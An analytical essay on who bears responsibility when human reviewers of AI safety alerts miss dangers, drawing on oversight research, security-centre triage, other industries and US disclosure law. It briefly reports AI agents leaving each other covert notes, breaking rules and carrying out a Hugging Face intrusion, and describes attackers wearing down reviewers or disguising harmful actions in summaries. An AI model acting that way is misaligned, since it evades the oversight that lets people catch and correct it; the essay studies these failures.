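The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied public employees such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Their instructions are often vague or contradictory and they have too many cases, so they develop habits for coping with the work. Lipsky argued that these habits become the policy the public experiences, whatever the legislature intended.

Conversation reviewers are in a similar position. If they routinely dismiss violent chats that a user labels as fiction, the company has a policy of ignoring threats labelled as fiction, even if no executive considered one. Escalation officers also make policy when they learn which kinds of case the lawyers always refuse and stop sending those cases. The central policy team may be the last to learn of these practices because it sees totals rather than individual cases.

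The strongest reply is that Lipsky's workers were hard to supervise. A police officer talks to people on the street, where his chief can't watch him. A reviewer at an AI company makes every decision in software that can record it, and her employer could discover within a week that she dismisses every alert about fiction. If the employer never checks, it has let her habit become the rule. She is still responsible for dismissing a particular chat that plainly alarmed her, but the people who could have seen and changed the pattern are responsible for it.

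### Operators and reviewers as shields

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, even if they had little control.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a jammed valve. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and for weeks managers had tolerated trouble in the pipe where the accident began. The operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

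An engineer who acknowledges an AI safety alert could easily end up in this position. If she had good reason to think that the software had already stopped the agent, a headline saying that OpenAI's reviewer "let the agent run" on 20 September, when the automatic stop failed, would be literally defensible but quite unfair. An escalation officer could likewise take the blame for a bad summary, or for the lawyers' refusal to let him warn a victim. The people who set central policy are the most likely to benefit, because they made their decisions long before anyone was looking for someone to blame.

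But blame doesn't always fall on the nearest person. Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians couldn't have known about the software fault, the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, and the manufacturer took the blame. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs likewise sued OpenAI and its chief executive, not the reviewers. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, and she doesn't estimate how common crumple zones are.

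A more serious objection is that the idea can be used to excuse people who did have control. In Elish's other main case, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, she accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but argues that the aircraft's design and their lack of practice made that information much harder to use. OpenAI's responders on 27 June knew about the message board and could probably have had the run stopped. Calling them a crumple zone would hide the fact that they made a judgment.

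Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, focuses on the decision to rely on human review. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies on human oversight and finds two flaws. People are generally poor at the oversight that the policies expect of them. The policies nevertheless make it easier to justify using a faulty system, and they shift the blame for its mistakes to front-line operators. Green has since made a similar point about the people who review bans on Gmail accounts, who have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

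For AI companies, this means that anyone who cites human review as a safeguard should have to show that it works. If executives approve a risky training run because an engineer will be on call, they should have evidence that on-call engineers catch the problems that matter. They should also know whether escalation officers correct the first reviewer's mistakes or repeat them. OpenAI has not published figures on either question.

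The best reply to Green comes from Green himself, who calls it an "open empirical question" how far better design could improve oversight and discusses a study in which staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. Poor oversight may also be better than the alternatives. Green writes about government algorithms, which an agency can often decline to use, leaving the decision to a person. But a company that removed human reviewers from user alerts would have to either let software call the police or call nobody.

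### Does responsibility follow control and knowledge?

Though these writers differ, their arguments fit the principle that people should answer for what they could control and what they knew or should have known. Sometimes this principle makes it clear who is responsible. An engineer is responsible for ignoring a case if she can read the whole log, has the right to pause the run and works under a rule that plainly covers the case. If she correctly applies a rule that excludes the case, as a strict reading of "imminent" may have excluded the Tumbler Ridge account, the people who wrote the rule are responsible.

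Personal incentives make the answer less clear. The reviewer with the 10% threshold knew what was in the case and could have escalated it, but her managers penalized her for false alarms. On Thompson's account, that pressure reduces her responsibility but doesn't excuse her. Her managers are responsible for the cases that any ordinary person would have dismissed under the same pressure.

The principle works least well when one level of an organization has the knowledge and another has the authority. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege such a split, in which executives overruled the investigators, perhaps without reading the chats. If responsibility requires both knowledge and control, neither group is responsible, which can't be right. Leaders could also avoid responsibility by choosing not to read the chats.

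A better version holds each group responsible for the part of the decision that it could have improved. People with knowledge but no authority have to pass on what they know accurately, and say so if they think the resulting decision is wrong. People with authority have to ask for the information they need before they refuse, and they are responsible for the refusal. The people who designed the process are responsible for separating knowledge from authority, because they could have let an investigator make the referral herself or required the executive to read the chats.

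That works less well when nobody has the knowledge. In the invented payroll case, three engineers each saw one suspicious login in the same week, and none of them had reason to think it was part of a pattern. No individual dismissal was clearly wrong. Until the escalation officer searched the old alerts, only the people who decide whether the system shows reviewers similar past cases could have connected the three logins. If they never thought of showing those cases, they are to blame only if they should have, which depends on how often such patterns had appeared before. After a company's first such incident, they can no longer be excused for not having thought of it.

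## Experiments and field studies of people who review alerts

No AI company has published how many real dangers its front-line reviewers dismiss. Psychologists have measured similar errors in the laboratory, using simpler material such as pictures of luggage. Other researchers have studied people who review alerts for a living, mostly in computer security. The experiments can isolate a cause, but the participants know that missing something won't hurt anyone. The field studies cover people with real managers and deadlines, but they seldom show how much those people missed, because a danger that everyone overlooked usually leaves no record.

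### Rare dangers are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss targets more often just because the targets are rare. Participants searched images in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

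Trained people also show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes it in radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although such figures also include targets missed for other reasons.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes something close to a reflex, in which people who have seen many empty images get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer too soon. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched, and attributed most of the misses to that drift. A screen that asks for confirmation might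 help a reviewer who closes cases too fast, but one whose mind has wandered needs a shorter shift.

Few remedies have worked. Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together, but only one helped. In that one, the experimenters inserted short bursts in which targets were common and told people how they had done. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested the related idea of adding extra known cancers to the ordinary images. This caught no more cancers than having two people screen each image.

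An AI company could copy these methods by planting test alerts among the real ones. At the hypothetical company with 100,000 alerts a year, ten of them dangerous, managers would have to plant about 1,000 to make one alert in a hundred dangerous. At that rate, Wolfe's participants still missed 30%. To reach one in ten, managers would have to plant about 11,000, which looks like a lot of extra work to keep reviewers attentive.

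Planted alerts are much more useful for measuring misses than a random sample of ordinary dismissals, which would rarely contain a real danger. Whoever planted the alerts also knows the right answer. If reviewers dismiss 30 out of 100 planted alerts, their true miss rate for alerts of that kind is probably between 20% and 40%. But people can only plant dangers that someone has already imagined. Before May 2026, probably nobody at OpenAI would have thought to plant an alert about agents leaving each other notes in a package store.

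The tasks also differ greatly. Participants in these experiments glance at a picture for something they could recognise at once, whereas a reviewer of AI alerts may spend ten minutes on a log without knowing what a dangerous one looks like. It is reasonable to expect rarity to make these reviewers less watchful, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

### People who oversee AI agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check an AI agent's programming. Thirty-six people, most of whom rated themselves intermediate programmers, each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent wrote two correctly. Two others contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. The last two contained a "silent defect", where the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions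 had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though part of that difference may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Still, a manager deciding which dismissals to recheck would do better to look at how quickly the reviewer closed them than to ask how certain the reviewer was.

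Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Companies that choose on-call staff for their familiarity with agents may therefore be using the wrong criterion.

A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If on-call staff behave similarly, their vigilance in the week after an incident is a poor guide to how carefully they will read alerts in a quiet month.

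Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. Part of the gain may come from practice rather than feedback. Reviewers of user alerts rarely get this kind of feedback on the cases they dismiss.

The participants were checking work they had requested themselves, so they most resemble the OpenAI employees who decide whether their own paused session can continue. A dedicated reviewer has an advantage because an alert tells her where to look. But a third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent defect, and real dangers are far rarer among alerts.

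Reviewers also have to judge whether what they notice is risky. OpenAI's responders on 27 June noticed the message board and judged that the test could go on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured agreement in such judgements by having reviewers label 125 actions by AI agents as risky or not. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This means that some of what a company counts as reviewer error is really disagreement about risk. Retraining the reviewers would not remove that disagreement unless the people who write the criteria first decided which reviewers were right.

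*Oversight Has a Capacity* also argues that sending more cases to a reviewer can make a system less safe. Each request uses some of the reviewer's attention, so a monitor that escalates five hundred actions a day may protect the company less than one that escalates five. This is usually called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve an agent's requests so often that they stop paying attention to them.

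Companies have reported the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. These companies are probably right, though they also have a commercial reason to say this, because they sell agents and customers like agents that interrupt them less. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit the weakness by wearing reviewers down or by showing them summaries that make a harmful action look harmless. An escalation officer who reads only a summary would be an easy target for the second method.

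### What accountability does to vigilance

Executives often respond to a missed danger by promising to hold people accountable. Whether this makes the next reviewer more careful depends on what she is held accountable for and when she finds that out.

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. This bias can lead people to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it, or to follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In a simulated flight task, participants who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. Wilkins counts this experiment among those in which accountability improved performance, but notes that there is surprisingly little research on accountability where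 people work with machines.

Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. The most likely reason that making pilots accountable had no significant effect is that they already expect to answer for a crash, so the experimenters could do little to make them feel more accountable. An on-call engineer at an AI company is in much the same position, which is a reason to doubt that stern warnings will improve her work.

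Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the wider research helps to explain such mixed results. They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought only under particular conditions. People think hardest when they know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached their decision to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and hasn't revealed which answer it prefers. They tend to give the answer the audience wants if they know what it is, and to defend their decision if they have already made it.

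An inquiry after a disaster meets few of these conditions, because by then everyone knows what the right answer was. A reviewer who expects questions only after a disaster will focus on avoiding blame for one, perhaps by escalating every alert. A manager could do better by discussing ten closed alerts with her each week, chosen at random from those she dismissed and those she escalated. She would then have to explain her reasoning before anyone knew how the cases turned out. The manager would also need to hide any irritation about false alarms, or she would learn to give the answer he wanted.

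### Whom observers blame

Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans whom they blamed for hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver stayed on a fatal course and the second driver failed to step in, both were at fault, and people blamed the human more. On a 100-point scale, the gap was about 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants, and about 11 points when the researchers presented the crashes as realistic newspaper articles. It was only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people, which is the best evidence of the five studies. People blamed the human more each time,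 but anyone who cites the research to show that the public makes scapegoats of human operators should mention the 2.6-point result.

In the same research, when a fully automated car killed someone, people gave the car or its maker about 76 points of blame. When a human had the job of watching the machine and did nothing, the figure fell to about 60. An executive at an AI company could get a similar benefit by appointing a reviewer who has no realistic chance of stopping anything. Elish calls this kind of arrangement a moral crumple zone. Awad and Levine did not repeat the comparison with the representative sample, so the drop in blame may be smaller than it looks.

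People may also assign blame differently when an AI chooses to cause harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a human and an AI system, one of which told the other to make money. When the recipient chose on its own to hack banks, participants put more of the blame on the hacker, whether it was the human or the AI. This suggests that people who read about the Hugging Face intrusion would blame the agents, and perhaps the company behind them, before they blamed an engineer who let a test run.

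Participants in both experiments chose between blaming a human and blaming a machine or its maker. Neither experiment asked them to divide blame among the people most relevant to responsibility inside a company: a reviewer who dismissed an alert, an officer who saw only her summary, and a policy team that wrote a vague rule. An experiment with those three roles would be cheap to run and would help predict how juries might see such a case.

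### Security centres, where most alarms are accurate and harmless

The closest existing equivalent to the staff who receive agent alerts is the security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who said of the false alarms that "we still have to look at them".

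For most of the alarms he was complaining about, the software had correctly detected activity that matched its rules, but the activity had a legitimate reason. Analysts call this a benign trigger. One company's security software raised an alarm every time the company sold a drop table, because attackers use the command "drop table" to delete data. The port sweep at OpenAI on 27 June would have looked like a benign trigger to an experienced analyst. It is efficient to look for an innocent explanation and stop after finding one, and on almost any other day this would have led to the right conclusion.

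In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the security centre of a supercomputing institute in Illinois. They sorted the alerts from the last 20 months by cause. At least 49% were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks. They couldn't classify another 24%. Only 0.01% belonged to successful attacks.

Yang and colleagues linked only 1,114 alerts to successful attacks over the 20 months. Even that number overstates how often a real danger appeared, because a single attack can set off many alerts. One break-in in November 2021 produced 1,101 alerts, so nearly all of the 1,114 probably came from a single night.

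Software blocked some of the activity automatically, but about 13,800 alerts a day were left for a team of nine. If all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day of the year and did nothing else, they would have 19 seconds for each alert. They can't read every alert carefully, so some of the review in such a centre is deciding which alerts to ignore.

The November break-in shows the effect on response times. The attacker got in at 03:42. The first alert came two minutes later and more than a thousand followed, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 07:11. Over the years, successful attacks tended to begin outside working hours, but the team discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning, even though the centre officially operates around the clock. OpenAI also pages its staff at all hours, but that doesn't mean they work equally well at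 4 a.m.

Security teams share some of AI companies' problems with information. To reduce the number of alerts, the monitoring software merged repeated scans into a single alert and discarded the list of machines that the attacker had scanned, so only about half of the alerts identified a target. Undocumented exceptions also cause trouble. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without recording it. An analyst at another centre told Alahmadi and colleagues about a large amount of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had mentioned to her team. An engineer trying to find out whether someone approved an AI agent's web access can face the same lack of records.

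Front-line analysts can usually dismiss an alarm, and they often write and adjust the detection rules, which gives them more influence over the criteria than reviewers have under OpenAI's published process. Analysts at an outside contractor can do less about what they find. "We don't have the authority to shut down communications," one said. The customer makes that decision. An in-house analyst can ask her manager directly.

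Contractors also have a reason to over-report. One engineer said that most analysts "are afraid not to raise" warnings to the customer. They worry about looking incompetent, and some worry about fines. This resembles the crying wolf that Takáts described in banks, but the evidence here comes from people who work in the trade rather than from a model. Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how many of the extra warnings were useful.

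Even when front-line reviewers do their job and escalate a warning, the people above them may ignore it. Before the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target, software detected the intruders' program and the company's analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the security team in Minneapolis ignored it. The software could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Many security teams switch off automatic deletion because they have seen too many false alarms to let software interrupt the business.

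Analysts who make the right decision may not know why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six real cases from their own systems. The analysts correctly separated true alarms from false ones 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case well. The sample is small and comes from one centre, though the analysts were full-time professionals working with familiar data.

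If AI reviewers are similar, the note with an escalated alert will often give the wrong reason for a sound suspicion. An officer who checks the stated reason and finds nothing might dismiss a real danger. A reviewer who has to justify herself later may also be unable to say what her grounds were, even if she was right to worry. This is a problem if the law protects only beliefs that are reasonable as well as honest.

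It is mostly unknown how many attacks these centres miss. Yang and colleagues came closer than most to finding out, because the institute keeps detailed reports on every successful attack it discovers. Of the 11 between 2018 and 2022, four could not have been detected from the network alerts, even by an analyst who read every alert perfectly. If anyone is responsible for that sort of failure, it is the people who choose what to monitor. The count excludes attacks that nobody discovered.

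### Banks, child protection and aviation

Other fields divide the work differently, as the table shows.

| Field | Who can dismiss a case | Who decides on the serious step | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Front-line analysts | In-house managers, or the customer of an outside contractor | Analysts and engineers write many of the detection rules |
| Banking | Staff who review transaction alerts | A compliance officer decides whether to report to the authorities | The bank, within rules set by regulators |
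| Online child protection | Platform staff before a report, police after it | The platform decides whether to report and the police whether to investigate | The law defines what US platforms must report; each platform sets its own detection methods |
| Aviation incidents in the US | The person involved, by not filing a report | The regulator, airline or manufacturer decides what to change | The regulator and NASA, which runs the reporting system |

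In banks, junior staff clear most of the alerts that software raises about customers' transactions. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, reported in 2018 that 19 large banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. Banks that kept track heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4% of their reports, so reviewers almost never learn whether they were right. The other 96% weren't necessarily useless, because investigators can use a report without telling the bank. The group also has an interest in the result, since it wants lighter duties for its members. Gara and colleagues' comparison of Italian banks before and after inspections is better evidence about usefulness.

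Nobody knows how much money laundering banks miss, but some of it may never trigger an alert. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in 2024, prosecutors said that it had left about 92% of its transactions by volume outside automatic monitoring for six years. Even a careful reviewer would not have seen an alert about those transactions. OpenAI created a similar gap on a smaller scale when it started monitoring its coding agents before it monitored its research runs.

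Child protection has the largest volume of reports. American platforms report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports on to the police. It received about 36 million in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed 66 people involved in the system for a 2024 study and concluded that the police could not tell which reports to investigate first. Two reports could look almost identical even though one would lead to a child in danger and the other to nothing. Platforms often left out details that would have helped, such as whether users were sharing an image as a joke or out of outrage.

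The number of reports fell to about 20.5 million in 2024, in large part because the clearing house began to let platforms combine reports about the same viral material. A rise or fall in the police referrals an AI company announces may also reflect a change in counting. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, far too few to overwhelm the police. If other companies follow and thresholds drop, though, officers will need enough detail to rank one report above another, as they already do with reports from platforms.

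Aviation has a system for reporting events that set off no alarm. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. Its analysts read the accounts, remove names and warn the regulator about hazards. They now receive more than 100,000 accounts a year. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation also get some protection from penalties, so some probably file for that reason. This does little harm, since NASA wants the information whatever the motive.

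The reports are voluntary, so NASA cautions that they can't be used to measure how often anything happens. A rise in reports may mean more near misses or more pilots willing to report them. The system is still a good model for cases like the one in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents breaking rules. A pilot's report goes to an agency that doesn't employ her and can't fine her, while OpenAI's newer framework sends an employee's report to senior colleagues at the same company.

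### What carries over to AI alerts

The low-prevalence effect should be strongest among people who review user alerts, because they read one conversation after another and know that most are harmless. It should be weaker among engineers who respond to the most severe agent alerts, because a page in the middle of the night is unusual enough to get their full attention. If such pages become routine, that advantage will disappear. It would be a mistake to apply the 30% miss rate from the luggage experiment to either group.

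Experience with benign triggers carries over to agent alerts, but it could do harm. A security analyst learns which alarms are harmless because the same causes recur for years. Agents can behave in ways nobody has seen before, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. A responder who dismisses an alert because it resembles a hundred harmless ones is relying on experience that may no longer apply. Files on old alerts are therefore less useful to an AI company in the weeks after it starts training a new model than they are to a bank or a security centre. In those weeks, it would be sensible to require two readers for dismissals that normally need one.

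The number of alerts is also likely to change faster than staffing can. Security centres already have this problem on a smaller scale. At the Illinois institute, alerts rose sharply in 2018 when a new variant of a malicious program began scanning the internet, and again in 2022 after the discovery of a serious flaw in widely used software. AI developers can cause a similar jump by releasing a model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two AI systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. People had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's to reach the same reliability target. A company that switched from the second system to the first would have given its reviewers about a third more to read, and could not have predicted this from the accuracy scores.

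The reviewers might not complain, either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can outpace human oversight long before any visible failure, as reviewers start to approve things by reflex. A team that has stopped reading its alerts looks the same as a team that is coping well, because both close them on time. Managers therefore need to decide in advance what to do when there are more alerts than people can read properly. They could, for example, pause some of the agents or bring in more staff. Otherwise each reviewer will decide for herself what to skip, and it would be unfair to hold her alone responsible for what she skipped.

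The research on accountability justifies asking reviewers to explain a sample of their decisions, which takes little effort and would be worth doing anyway, but we can't use it to predict how many more dangers they would catch. The research on blame is a weaker guide because the gap in the representative sample was small and no participants judged a company with several levels of staff.

AI companies could produce better evidence than any of these fields. A bank can't find out which customers were criminals among those whose alerts it dismissed, but an AI company that keeps complete logs of its agents can search them when it learns of a new kind of misbehaviour and count how often reviewers saw it and dismissed it. OpenAI has already replayed the Hugging Face activity through its new monitors. It could do the same with the alerts its staff dismissed, and give the results to the reviewers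 as well as the people who design the monitors. Alerts about users are harder to check, because the company would have to learn from the police what happened to the people it reported, and it would still know almost nothing about the people it didn't report.

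## Legal protection for acting on an alert in good faith

No single American law protects everyone from being sued for acting in good faith on an AI safety alert, such as by sending the police to the home of a user who turns out to be harmless. Several older laws protect parts of this work. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits companies' disclosure of customers' messages but makes an exception for emergencies. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online services that remove material they find objectionable. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that warn one another about computer attacks. Congress wrote all three before ChatGPT existed, so it is often unclear how well they apply to AI companies.

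| Act | Main American protection | Whom it protects | State of mind required | Does it cover an AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the police about a user | Emergency exception and defence in the Stored Communications Act | The company and its employees | Good-faith belief in an emergency, which courts expect to be reasonable | Disputed |
| Suspending an account | Section 230(c)(2), and the terms of service | The company; the text does not mention employees | Good faith under Section 230 | Probably |
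| Stopping an AI agent or test run | No specific law; the company controls its own systems | The company | None | No special protection to apply |
| Warning another company | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, while in force | The company and its employees | None, if the warning meets the Act's conditions | Yes |

### Telling the police about a user

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2702*, a company that offers the public an electronic communication service may not knowingly reveal the contents of stored messages. But it may give them to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the company to disclose anything.

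Congress has loosened this test since it created the exception in 2001. At first a provider had to "reasonably" believe there was an "immediate" danger. Congress dropped both words for the contents of messages in 2002, and for customer records, such as names and addresses, in 2006. The disclosure still has to be urgent, but the danger no longer has to be immediate. If a user says he will attack a named school next month and the police need the time to find him, a reviewer could justifiably call that an emergency. OpenAI's "credible and imminent" test may therefore have been stricter than this law required.

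If a company unlawfully reveals a user's messages, the user can sue for at least $1,000 under the U.S. Code's *§2707. Civil action* (2019), with punitive damages possible if the violation was wilful. The same section gives the company "a complete defense", under this law or any other, if it relied in good faith on a statutory authorisation. Section 2703(e) also bars lawsuits against providers and their officers, employees and agents for giving information as this law authorises.

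*Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services, L.L.C.* (2017), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, shows how broadly the defence can apply. Early one morning in August 2014, a Louisiana couple put out a fire at their home and told police they suspected a former employee. At 3 p.m. a detective asked Verizon for the man's phone records. He told a Verizon employee he wanted to know where the man had been that day, not where he was now. She sent him a form, on which he ticked "yes" to a question about danger of death or serious injury and wrote that someone had set the house on fire with victims inside. Verizon sent the records at about 4:15.

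A state judge later found that no emergency had justified getting the records without a warrant and barred prosecutors from using them. The suspect, Matthew Alexander, sued Verizon for $5 million and lost. The appeals court asked only whether Verizon had behaved reasonably given what it knew. Verizon had a signed form from an officer, with his badge number, and the court held that the company did not have to check whether the officer's claim was right.

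An AI company could cite this case after referring a harmless user, since the court protected Verizon even though another judge had found no emergency. But a referral from an AI company usually begins with the company's own interpretation of a conversation, without any certification from a police officer, so a court would have to examine that interpretation directly. Verizon also handed over only call and location records, which are less revealing than months of conversation.

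Courts disagree about what good faith means. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, chose an objective test, as two other appeals courts had done. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also considers what the company actually knew. In *Sams v. Yahoo! Inc* (2013), it protected Yahoo because the subpoenas looked valid and the company had no reason to suspect a problem. It would not have protected a company that knew a subpoena was invalid. If an escalation officer writes, "This isn't an emergency, but let's send it to be safe," that message could defeat the defence in California. A court in Texas would ask whether a reasonable company could have seen an emergency in the same chats.

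The Act refers to what "the provider" believes, which is unclear when its staff disagree. The Fifth Circuit did not have to decide whose belief counted as Verizon's, because it thought the company had acted reasonably even if the employee who spoke to the detective had released the records herself. If an investigator at an AI company thinks a threat is urgent but the lawyer who approves the referral privately doubts it, a court in California might have to decide whose belief counts. The safest practice is for whoever approves the referral to record why they think the case is an emergency, instead of relying on the belief of someone two levels below them.

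The emergency exception also allows disclosure only to a governmental entity. *18 USC 2711* defines that as a department or agency of the United States or of a state, including a state's subdivisions. This matters for Tumbler Ridge because the definition excludes the RCMP. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the exception would have let OpenAI send the June 2025 chats to the FBI but not directly to the RCMP. OpenAI could have given the RCMP the user's name and email address without the chats, because the Act lets a provider give customer records to anyone other than an American governmental entity.

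Other exceptions could fill part of the gap. A provider may reveal messages with the user's lawful consent, and a company might argue that users consent when they accept a privacy policy that mentions emergencies. A provider may also reveal messages when this is necessarily incident to protecting its own rights or property. Anthropic could have used that exception when a man threatened to blow up its headquarters, but it would not help with a threat against a school. Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime, but it fits user alerts poorly because the software searches for such messages.

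### The December ruling on ChatGPT

All this assumes that the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT. On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley, the federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases, wrote that OpenAI and Altman "have not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT", according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. They also had not shown that it applied to messages from the shooter's second account.

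Corley was deciding whether to keep court records secret. The public can normally see such records, so OpenAI had to give specific, compelling reasons for sealing them. CityNews reports that she found a "blanket" request particularly inappropriate because the press had already published much of the material. OpenAI also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), the RCMP knew of the request and took no position on it. The province opposed it.

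Corley ruled only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point in one dispute about secrecy. She did not find that the Act can never apply to ChatGPT, and she was not deciding whether an employee who reports a user to the police has a defence. Another trial judge could disagree with her, and she could rule differently herself if a later motion argued the point more fully.

Several lawyers think the Act does apply. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that a chatbot prompt resembles a search query or a web form, which courts have treated as the contents of electronic communications even though only a computer receives them. She notes that a federal agent seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records cited the Act, but concedes that he may have just reused his standard template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a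 panel that agreed many AI chatbots are probably covered. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* reaches a similar conclusion and argues that the Act probably stops civil litigants from demanding users' chats from OpenAI.

However, the Act's ban on revealing contents applies to companies that store or process data for customers only if they have no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. OpenAI reads conversations to enforce its usage policies, so a court could decide that the human review behind a user alert takes the conversation outside that part of the Act. Pfefferkorn's argument would then depend on the part that covers communication services, which has no such condition.

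If the Act doesn't apply, its ban on revealing messages doesn't limit what the company can tell the RCMP, but the company also loses the Act's complete defence. The user could still sue under state law for defamation or invasion of privacy.

California has a separate protection for people who call the police. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank*, a bank employee wrongly suspected that a customer's cheque was counterfeit and called the police, who detained her. The California Supreme Court held in 2004 that the bank had an absolute privilege to make the report. In 2020 the state legislature removed that privilege for reports that the caller knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. Other reports by companies and individuals are still privileged, whether or not the caller provides a communication service. The privilege would probably protect an honest but careless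 reviewer from most state-law claims, but it could not override a federal ban on disclosure.

### Reports of child exploitation

American law is much clearer when a reviewer finds apparent child sexual abuse material. The U.S. Code's *§ 2258A. Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a provider with actual knowledge of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A provider may also report signs that someone is planning such an offence, but it does not have to do so or to monitor its users.

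The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. It also raised the maximum fine for a large provider's first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000.

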